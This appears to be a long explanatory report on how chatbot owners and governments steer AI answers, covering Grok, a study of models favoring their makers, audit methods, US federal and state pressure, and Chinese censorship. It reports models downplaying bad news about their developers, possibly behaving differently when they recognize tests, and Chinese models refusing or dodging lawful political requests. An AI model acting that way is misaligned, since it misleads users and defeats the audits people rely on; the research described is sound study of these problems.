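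At the end of May 2026, Grok still had less than 5 percent of the market for AI assistants, compared with 46 percent for ChatGPT, 28 percent for Gemini and 10 percent for Claude, according to estimates by the data company Sensor Tower that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX's Grok Bot had reached 800,000 paid weekly users by November, but that Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with revenue.

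None of these figures shows whether Grok gained or lost customers because of its slant. Some people may have left because of the Hitler posts, while others joined because they wanted a less liberal chatbot. Grok also competes with companies that had far more users to begin with.

xAI also kept its government customers. Six days after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, the same maximum it offered Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a pollution lawsuit over xAI's data center near Memphis. It argued that shutting off the center's power would threaten AI work that "supports the Department of War's military operations", as quoted by Bode and Masnick on the blog Techdirt.

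SpaceX can also afford to lose some chatbot customers because it has several other sources of income, so market discipline works less well on it than on a company that depends on its chatbot. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes leases of computing power, a coding company it had acquired, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. A user who leaves Grok for Claude may therefore still add indirectly to SpaceX's revenue.

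### Whether chatbots protect their makers

Musk is unusual among owners in announcing his political aims, but every developer has an interest in its own reputation. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots play down bad news about the companies that made them. They registered their main hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward.

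Researchers collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies, mostly from The New York Times and from links on Hacker News, a technology forum. They gave the stories to 21 models, three from each company, using 25 prompts. Some prompts asked whether the story was accurate or whether its author was fair. Others asked whether the user should boycott the company, whether its leaders should leave, or how regulators should respond.

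Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on its tone, its content and whether it left out anything important. Finke and Casper averaged the three scores and fitted this equation:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

Here μ is the overall average. The next four terms account for some models being more positive than others (α), some stories being less damaging (β), some judges being more generous (γ) and some prompts leading to kinder answers (ν). χ is +½ when the story concerns the model's own maker and −½ when it doesn't, and ε is the unexplained remainder. θ is the partiality, meaning the extra favorability of a company's models toward that company. Finke and Casper rescaled it to run from −1 to +1.

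An example with invented numbers shows why the adjustments were needed. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok scores 0.50 on stories about other companies and 0.55 on stories about xAI, while models without any such bias score 0.50 and 0.40. The unbiased models' lower score on the xAI stories means those stories are more damaging, so a neutral Grok should also have dropped by 0.10. Grok's partiality is therefore 0.15, whereas comparing only its own two scores would give 0.05.

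| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | Grok 4.20: 0.183; Grok Build 0.1: 0.130; Grok 4.3: 0.130 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | V3.2: 0.133; R1: 0.065; V4 Pro: 0.048 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | Sonnet 4: 0.057; Sonnet 4.6: 0.047; Opus 4.7: 0.037 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | gpt-oss-120b: 0.047; GPT-4o: 0.032; GPT-5.5: 0.031 |
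| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | Qwen3 235B: 0.015; Qwen3.6 Plus: −0.001; Qwen3.6 Flash: −0.003 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | Llama 4 Maverick: 0.017; Llama 3.3: −0.007; Llama 3: −0.026 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.000; Gemini 2.0 Flash: −0.009; Gemma 4: −0.025 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies and absent for the other three. On the original five-point scale, xAI's models favored their maker by about 0.6 points and OpenAI's by about 0.14. Finke and Casper think even the smaller effects would matter in real use.

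One of the stories was about Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions. When a prompt asked how the user should change their dealings with xAI because of it, Grok 4.3 recommended no change and called the behavior a "transient reasoning quirk". Claude models' answers tended to cast doubt on bad news about Anthropic. A keyword search flagged possible suspicion that the story was false in 22 percent of their answers about Anthropic, compared with 9 percent of those about other companies.

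Several checks support the main result. The judges did not favor the companies that had made them, and the result barely changed after adjusting for whether a story appeared after a model's training data ended. The figures for DeepSeek and Alibaba rest on few stories, so they might not hold for other news.

The figure for xAI may partly reflect politics. Among the stories the researchers considered, those about xAI were the most controversial on average. If Grok is generally more skeptical of politically charged reporting, it would defend xAI more often than other companies even without favoring its maker. The equation adjusts for Grok's general tone but not for added skepticism toward politically charged stories.

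Finke and Casper don't know why the partiality exists, but they suggest three possible causes. A company may have trained for it on purpose. They point out that Anthropic, in the document describing Claude's intended character, asks Claude to be careful about causing "reputational, legal, political, or financial harms to Anthropic". A company may also have produced the partiality by accident, for instance by training on employees' writing, which may be more favorable to the employer. Or the model may have inferred on its own that protecting its maker is useful.

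Grok 4's behavior in 2025 makes the last explanation more plausible. According to xAI, the model could identify its maker and tried to match the company's views without being instructed to. But a motive is evidently not enough to produce partiality, since Google and Meta have as much reason to protect their reputations as OpenAI does, and their models showed none.

Customers have no obvious reason to want a chatbot that defends its manufacturer, so demand can't explain this bias as it might explain pandering. Competition offers some protection, because xAI's rivals have no reason to make their chatbots defend it. Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use systems from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work.

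### How outsiders can detect steering

Customers can punish steering only if they notice it. Suppose an owner values a slant at $50 million a year, and the company would lose $400 million a year if every customer who disliked the slant noticed it. If the loss is proportional to the share of those customers who notice, the slant is worthwhile when fewer than one in eight do. Published prompts, outside audits and leaks can all raise that share, though each exposes different things.

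When a developer publishes a system prompt, outsiders can read its instructions in plain language. On GitHub, they can also see when xAI changed a line, which let Willison connect the company's explanation to a specific edit. US government purchasing rules give suppliers another reason to disclose such instructions.

But a system prompt reveals only one method of steering. Nothing in Grok 4's published prompt explained why the model searched for Musk's opinions. Training data, raters' guidelines and filters can stay secret even when the prompt is public, so a company that publishes its prompts could move its steering into training. Outsiders also have to trust that the company uses the prompt it publishes. The "white genocide" episode showed that, at least before xAI tightened its checks, an employee could change the live prompt without the company's approval.

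Audits measure the answers, so they can find a slant whatever its source. Their main difficulty is that a subtle slant takes many answers to detect. As a rough illustration, suppose scores typically vary by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual confidence level. Detecting a partiality of 0.148 would take about 45 answers about the company and 45 about others, while detecting one of 0.036 would take about 760 of each. Finke and Casper collected more than 4,600 answers from Anthropic's models alone. A user who asks one question cannot see the pattern.

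Audits also have to be repeated, because developers can change a chatbot at any time. The MIT election study put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, so it could compare answers before and after an update. Chara Podimata, one of its researchers, told Fortune that such studies should become a staple of every US election. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested the default consumer models of six developers, including Grok 4.3, which is closer to what voters see than a test through an interface for programmers. It used 15 ordinary questions about voting and five about disputed claims for each state, and compared answers in English and Spanish.

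A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Two Claude models mentioned the possibility of being tested in at least 23 of the answers Finke and Casper collected. For all four companies whose models were clearly partial, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least. Developers may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at recognizing tests. The study's results are consistent with either explanation.

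Even a perfect audit can't show what a company intended, but a leak can, because it exposes the instruction or the person who gave it. The February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump came to light only because Grok displayed its reasoning, and users understood its purpose immediately. The May change drew attention because Grok mentioned South Africa in answers about baseball. Both changes were crude, but a rater guideline that slightly favored one party's tax policy would not produce such absurd answers, and the public might learn of it only if an employee spoke up.

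Chatbots can disclose some conflicts of interest themselves. In a small share of the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 volunteered that Anthropic had made them, and sometimes advised the user to read their analysis with that in mind. No other model in the study did this. Finke and Casper suggest that developers should train models to include such warnings with their answers. A warning could identify the model's developer, but it would not reveal an instruction the developer wanted to hide.

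## Pressure from the United States government

An owner who steers a chatbot risks losing customers. A government can change the owner's incentives by giving contracts to companies whose answers it likes, or by threatening companies whose answers it dislikes.

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, sets out the standard theory of how governments capture the press. In their model, news outlets learn something damaging about the government, which can pay each of them to keep quiet. If all but one accept, the remaining outlet can publish alone and win the whole audience for the story. The government therefore must offer each outlet about what an exclusive would be worth. If that is $10 million, silencing three independent outlets costs $30 million, and silencing thirty costs $300 million.

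By this reasoning, a market with only a handful of leading American developers is fairly easy to capture. Chatbots may make capture even easier, because a company gains from resisting only if people notice that its answers are more honest and switch to it, and few users check or compare answers. A government can also use a purchasing rule or a legal threat to pressure all the developers at once, with little more effort than pressuring one, instead of paying each separately.

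The theory fits the United States only loosely, because federal officials have mostly tried to change the slant of chatbots' answers rather than suppress a particular story. A government can see at once whether a newspaper printed a story, but it has to measure a chatbot's slant over many answers.

### The government as a customer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The neutrality condition bars developers from intentionally putting partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also lists ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism, according to joint comments by three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge,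 Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026). All the ideas the groups quote are associated with the left.

In December, the White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) directs agencies to write the two principles into new contracts, add them to existing ones where practicable, and update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies must ask each supplier for its acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask for system prompts, details of filters, the supplier's own bias tests, and any changes it made to comply with the rules of a foreign government or US state. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance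 isn't binding for national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

An agency that follows these instructions will rely heavily on what the vendor tells it. Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government use, proposed more detailed terms in June 2026. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that the draft forbids a contractor to embed partisan judgments intentionally through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved sources, system prompts or other settings. This list covers most of the ways to steer a chatbot. A contractor that identified a change that materially increased bias would have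 seven days to report it. If the contractor didn't fix a violation after written notice, the government could end the contract and charge the contractor some of the cost of removing the system.

The draft would let the government test models for bias and truthfulness without revealing its questions or methods. Secrecy would make it harder for suppliers to train models just to pass the tests, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests measured even-handedness or agreement with officials. The government would have to give its reasons for ending a contract, though by then the supplier might already have changed the model as a precaution.

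GSA's first draft, in January, drew complaints that it had no objective standard for unbiased AI, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The June version is more specific about the forbidden methods, but people can still disagree about which judgments are partisan. GSA took comments on that version until August 3.

### What developers changed

Developers' best-documented response was to begin publishing measurements of political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests soon after the order, and the budget office's December guidance gives prompt pairs on political topics, the method Anthropic used, as an example of a test that suppliers might report. But the companies also had reputations to protect, so the timing alone doesn't show that the order prompted the tests.

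An effect of this pressure on the chatbots' answers is harder to find. In The Washington Post's June 2026 test, three months after the deadline for agencies, GPT-5.5 still gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its answers. Gemini looked much more balanced than an earlier version had in Rozado's study, but Google also had commercial reasons to make that change.

The rules may also leave public chatbots unchanged. They apply to what agencies buy, and a developer can give an agency a different system prompt from the one in its consumer app. xAI did much the same for businesses that bought Grok.

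Federal contracts are small compared with the largest developers' revenue. The Defense Department's 2025 contracts were worth at most $200 million per company, which is 2 percent of OpenAI's revenue in one quarter of 2026. The money alone would give a developer little reason to change a product with a billion users. A developer might still comply because a federal contract helps it win other customers, or because the government can also investigate it.

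### The argument that hidden steering deceives customers

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed to treat some steering as deceiving customers. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. The FTC (2026) said it was responding to an order President Trump signed in December 2025, which directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

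The proposal applies an existing law, Section 5 of the FTC Act, to chatbots. Section 5 forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. A company can deceive people by leaving something out as well as by making a false statement.

The FTC begins with companies' advertising, quoting OpenAI on making AI "more useful and reliable", Anthropic on Claude being "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI on Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The agency concludes from such statements that companies have promised, at least by implication, to aim for the best answer their technology and resources allow. Customers rely on that promise and rarely check the answers, so a company that secretly aims at something else is likely to deceive them. The agency considers the company's motives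 irrelevant.

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the FTC's main example. In it, a developer trains its model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts, doesn't tell users, and keeps advertising the model as accurate.

The FTC's proposal largely exempts hallucinations. The agency does not treat it as deception in itself when an unreliable model gives the wrong date for a law, but it might find deception if the developer trained the chatbot, for political reasons, to give a wrong account of the law's effects. Sayyed (2026) criticizes the proposal on other grounds but calls this distinction sensible and wants the FTC to expand it.

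The exemption also makes economic sense. Developers already have good reason to reduce hallucinations, but the market may never correct a slant that a developer wants and customers don't notice.

Intent is difficult to prove, though. Finke and Casper found that some chatbots defend their makers but couldn't tell whether the companies had trained them to. The same is true of pandering, which can result from raters' preferences without anyone having chosen it. An agency that can demand internal documents has an advantage over outside auditors, who see only the chatbots' answers.

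A company can avoid the problem by telling users what it is doing. The FTC would accept a clear and prominent notice that a chatbot puts some other aim ahead of accuracy, but not a line in the terms of service. The further the chatbot departs from what people expect, the more prominent and lasting the notice has to be. xAI published Grok's July 2025 instructions on GitHub, where programmers could find them, but this would probably have failed the standard because most users would never look there.

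According to Inside Privacy (2026), the proposal covers undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", which would also include secretly favoring a sponsor. That case is the easiest to defend because the customer is being sold something and the company has made a specific promise. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after promising not to, the FTC could show that the promise was false without deciding which answers were politically fair.

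At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, with no effective date, and there has been no sign of a final version since. Even a final statement would only state how the agency interprets existing law, and a court could interpret it differently.

### The conflict with Colorado

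Colorado is the only state whose law the FTC singles out. In May 2026 the state replaced its original AI law with one on automated decision-making, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new law raises many of the same concerns as the original. It argues that a developer afraid of liability for discrimination might distort accurate results to even out outcomes across groups. In the FTC's view, hiding this from users would be deceptive, and Colorado's law couldn't excuse it.

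The disagreement is partly about whether correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on old decisions by managers who underrated women. Raising the women's scores would make the tool worse at predicting those managers' decisions but better at predicting who can do the job. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* argues that the FTC wrongly assumes such corrections always reduce accuracy. The agency's concern is more plausible where the original scores were correct and the company changed them only to even out the results.

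The legal argument is also uncertain. The FTC accepts that the FTC Act doesn't expressly override state laws, and claims only that it overrides those that conflict with it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that the agency hasn't identified any state law that requires a company to deceive anyone. A company could presumably obey Colorado's law and tell its users how it did so.

xAI had already sued Colorado over the original law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April. A federal court then barred the state from enforcing that law or any amended version until the state had written its rules and the court had ruled on the challenge, according to PPC Land. The case concerns discrimination law, so it may never settle what the government can require of a chatbot's political answers.

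### Free speech and the agency's authority

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. The critics included conservative and libertarian groups that often oppose regulation of any kind.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank, make the fullest free-speech argument. They say the FTC has power over commercial speech, such as advertisements, but most chatbot answers are not commercial, except for product advice that hides a financial interest. They argue that an account of a tax plan has the same protection as an encyclopedia article, which is protected even though the encyclopedia is sold.

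In 2004 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News was deceiving viewers with the slogan "Fair and Balanced", because deciding would have required the agency to judge the news itself. Szóka and colleagues think the same problem would arise with a chatbot that its maker calls accurate. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about state laws on social media, in which the Supreme Court wrote that deciding the right balance of private expression is "no job for government".

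The FTC can reply that it would enforce only what companies have promised. This argument is strongest when the promise is specific. In a case against the publisher of a book on diabetes, a court refused to judge whether the book's untested advice worked, but it let the FTC challenge an advertisement saying that science had proved the method could reverse the disease in 28 days, since no such test existed. The FTC could similarly challenge a developer that falsely advertised a score on a neutrality test. A promise to be "truth-seeking" is much vaguer, and courts often treat vague boasts as claims that no reasonable customer takes literally.

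The FTC's evidence about customers is weak. The agency states that people accept answers without further checking more than 90 percent of the time. Szóka and colleagues traced this figure to a magazine column about an Anthropic report, in which 8.7 percent of users checked important facts in their conversations with Claude. The others may have been busy or not cared much about the answer. The figure is also little evidence of whether they expected political neutrality. The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out that the agency must still show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable people. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) complains that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

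Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argue in comments quoted by CyberScoop that most language models already carry disclosures, so the FTC would struggle to prove deception. Whether that holds depends on the disclosure, since a warning that a chatbot can make mistakes prepares users for hallucinations but not for deliberate steering.

The disclosure option also raises a free-speech problem. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that a company would have to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy, even if it sincerely believes its choices make the answers better. Courts have been more willing to let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about a product. The three groups suggest that a law requiring developers to publish their system prompts might survive a challenge, because the prompts already exist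 and publishing them doesn't commit a company to any opinion about itself. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported at least some disclosure of this kind.

The government's roles as customer and enforcer overlap because GSA's draft would require contractors to supply a neutral, nonpartisan tool, and the FTC could then treat that commitment as a promise to the public. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC shouldn't, because a company makes such a statement to qualify for a contract, not because it thinks customers want to hear it. The three digital-rights groups accept that the government may generally choose what its own models output, but not what other models output.

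### Whether the standard is even-handed

Supporters of the proposal say that the main developers are already steering. The America First Legal Foundation, which the White House adviser Stephen Miller founded, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal in full. According to CyberScoop, the group claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic have programmed their models to present liberal values "as though they are objective, neutral positions". Most tests on American politics find a lean to the left, but they don't show that anybody chose it, and an accidental lean would not be steering as the FTC uses the term.

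The clearest evidence of deliberate steering concerns Grok. Musk publicly promised to change answers he disliked, and some then moved toward his opinions. CyberScoop notes that the FTC's proposal mentions neither these changes nor Musk. The proposal mentions Grok only in a footnote quoting its advertising, but it mentions Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration over military uses of its models, more than half a dozen times.

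The FTC's hypothetical examples follow the same pattern, mentioning "historical injustices", "so-called 'equity'" and employees' political agendas. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, published by Tech Policy Press, contrasts this language with the narrower legal analysis, which concerns what companies say about their models. The legal rule could apply equally to a chatbot that secretly favored conservatives. Developers trying to guess whom the agency will investigate are likely to consider the examples as well as the rule.

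### Pressure without a ruling

A government threat can lead a developer to change a chatbot's answers even if the government would lose in court. Fighting the threat would involve legal fees, bad publicity and months of executives' time, while softening a few answers takes very little money or effort. The three digital-rights groups warn that the vagueness of the FTC's proposal makes such informal coercion, often called jawboning, easier. Their main precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable. The commission couldn't ban a book, but distributors stopped supplying the listed titles, and the Supreme Court held the system unconstitutional.

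Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an answer will lead to an investigation costing $20 million. It has a reason to spend up to $1 million to avoid that risk, even if it is certain it would win. It would usually do so by making the answer blander or refusing to answer, so vague rules can produce evasive chatbots as well as biased ones.

The FTC can also burden a company before accusing it of anything, by ordering it to submit detailed reports. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with consumer chatbots, asking about safety practices, data handling and monetization, according to PPC Land. The inquiry focused on child safety, not political answers, but a developer that has received an order has a reason to avoid provoking another.

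### Demands by state attorneys general

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and one used that power over chatbots' answers to a political question a year before the FTC's proposal. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about a test in which six chatbots had to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers and demanded records of how they shaped their chatbots' answers.

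No agreed set of facts determines how presidents rank on antisemitism, so Bailey was treating an opinion as a false statement about a product. Declining to answer is usually the safest way for a chatbot to stay neutral, but Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had declined to give a ranking.

In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to 13 AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", after reports that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions or self-harm. They asked for safeguards including independent audits. The letter may have drawn support from both parties because officials can judge whether a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves without deciding which party is right. Market pressure is least likely to correct faults that users tend to reward, such as sycophancy.

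### Customers' wishes and officials' wishes

The FTC and its critics both rely on the market argument. The FTC writes that companies know their success "depends on their products' utility", and Szóka and colleagues call this the truest sentence in the proposal. They think the agency isn't needed because customers can compare chatbots and leave one they find biased. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law disagrees with both in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), calling it naive to assume that developers mainly want to give accurate answers.

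Customers can compare chatbots more easily than most products, but they may need hundreds of answers to detect a slight slant. The FTC is right that hidden steering can persist in a competitive market. Whether its remedy would help depends on how officials use the power it gives them.

In the earlier example, where political opinion runs from −1 to +1, a company that gives everyone one answer chooses its customers' average position, weighted by how much each customer matters to it. A government that can cancel contracts or open investigations works like one very important customer. If it has 20 percent of the weight and wants answers at +1, while the other customers average 0, the company moves to +0.2. If the next government wants −1, the company moves to −0.2, although neither public opinion nor the evidence has changed.

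If the company had started at −0.4 because its customers leaned left, the first government would have moved it to −0.12. Pressure from the right can therefore make a left-leaning chatbot more balanced, which is a fair point in favor of the administration's campaign. But this happens only when the chatbot and the government lean in opposite directions; the second government would have pushed the same chatbot further left, to −0.52. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF similarly warn that a future FTC could apply the same power to answers about vaccines, climate science or American history.

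Rules that help customers notice steering make a slant more costly to the company, whichever side it favors. Requiring developers to publish their system prompts would do this without officials having to decide which answers are right. It would have exposed Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, and it would just as readily expose another company's instruction to protect a Democrat. It would not reveal steering done in training, so outside auditors would still have to test the chatbots' answers.

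## Censorship and access to foreign markets

Foreign governments can also pressure a chatbot's developer, because they control access to customers in their countries. A government that bans certain answers changes the calculation behind the market argument, because the developer can lose access to the whole country over one subject, even if users there liked the answers.

### Leaving, complying everywhere or making a local version

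If a country prohibits criticism of its leader, a chatbot developer can leave the country, apply the ban to its chatbot everywhere, or offer a separate version there. Suppose the developer could earn $60 million a year in that country and earns $900 million a year in the rest of the world. Applying the ban everywhere costs $5 million a year and drives away 5 percent of customers elsewhere. A separate version costs $25 million, because the developer has to build it, test it and keep up with the country's rules, but it drives away no customers elsewhere.

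| Choice | Revenue elsewhere | Revenue in the country | Cost of complying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | $900m | $0 | $0 | $900m |
| Comply everywhere | $855m | $60m | $5m | $910m |
| Make a local version | $900m | $60m | $25m | $935m |

The local version earns the most, so a company that sells worldwide gives two different answers to the same question. But users often don't notice what a chatbot leaves out, so few customers elsewhere might leave if the company complied everywhere. Complying everywhere earns more than the local version if fewer than about 2.2 percent of them leave. If 1 percent left, it would bring in $946 million and become the best choice.

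If the country's market were worth only $15 million to the developer, a separate version would cost more than it earned. The developer would then leave the country, unless fewer than about 1.1 percent of its other customers objected to a worldwide ban. A small country can therefore affect answers everywhere if hardly anyone abroad cares about its leader.

Governments sometimes object to particular answers without threatening to shut the chatbot out completely. In February 2024, when asked whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. An Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts on X after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Grok was also praising Hitler that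 week, so Turkey was reacting partly to a broader malfunction.

### Country versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI has begun to make local versions of ChatGPT and is testing one for students in Estonia that uses the country's curriculum. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that in products offered directly to consumers, localization may change language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented." If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything it adds.

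Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, a technology group whose chairman is the brother of the United Arab Emirates' president. They were developing a version of ChatGPT for the country's government by further training the existing model. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. The public would keep the global version, with notices where Emirati law restricts an answer.

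OpenAI's promises about balance and notices cover what it sells directly to consumers, so they may not protect an official who uses the government version. OpenAI's rules for all its products would still apply to that version, and they forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale manipulation. A notice is also better suited to a missing fact than to a slant, because a chatbot that describes every royal decision warmly may leave no single omission to report.

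### China's rules

Chinese developers are based in China, so they can't avoid its rules by leaving the market. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the main regulation, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Companies registered 238 services in 2024.

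Chatbot companies in China do most of the censoring themselves. They must use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then checks how the models respond to politically sensitive questions. After a campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking political and pornographic content.

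Competition can do little to reduce chatbot censorship in China. A dissatisfied user can switch to another Chinese chatbot, but its developer has to follow the same rules, and China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government had censored elsewhere. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

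About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. The rate was about 8 percent for the Chinese models Baichuan and ChatGLM, so censorship didn't always produce more false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That error could be the result of censorship or an ordinary hallucination.

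Most of those models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including the Chinese models DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as petitioning. Each request had three versions, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government.

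| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were clearly responding to the mention of China, since a model that was merely cautious about politics would have refused all three versions about equally.

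The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilize others more often (60 percent) than requests to express an opinion (33 percent). Even when the activity supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 24 to 54 percent if the request involved mobilizing others. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism, because the government learns about problems from it, but suppress attempts to organize.

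However, the models were less selective than those censors and refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without trying to mobilize anyone. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests, three of the four Chinese models correctly labeled such criticism as non-mobilizing 95 percent of the time. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify some of the requests. Developers may block too much because they can be penalized for a forbidden answer but usually not for an unnecessary refusal.

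Overall refusal rates can hide censorship of particular subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of English prompts between July and September 2025, between GPT-5's 1.2 percent and GPT-4.1's 3.9 percent. But DeepSeek's refusals often concerned subjects such as freedom of speech in China. The language of the request also made a difference in Liu and colleagues' test, where the Chinese models dodged 23 percent of political requests in Chinese but only 2 percent in English. They did this without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels.

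### Hosted services and downloadable models

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run the models on their own computers. The download includes anything the model learned in training, but not any filter that runs on the developer's servers.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents that in early 2025, DeepSeek's hosted service answered some questions about Chinese social issues with only the error message "Content Exists Risk". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and got similar errors from Qwen3 Max, which suggests that a filter had stopped the questions before they reached the model.

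The same model can behave differently depending on which company's service a customer uses. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 refused 20 finance questions as "high risk" on Moonshot's own service but answered all 20 when researchers sent identical requests through another company. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Such refusals were rare, at 18 in almost 24,000 attempts, but they show that censorship can affect business customers who have no interest in politics.

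Other restrictions are in the models' weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites earlier research in which DeepSeek R1's censorship carried over to other models trained on its answers. In March 2026, researchers found similar evidence when they ran DeepSeek V3.2 with the safety filters off on Google's cloud service, which DeepSeek doesn't control. They asked for its opinions about China's leaders and institutions, and all 60 clear opinions it gave were favorable.

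A foreign company that builds a product on a Chinese model may adopt the model's political restrictions without knowing it, and may find it hard to predict which questions they will affect. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Refusals to criticize foreign leaders

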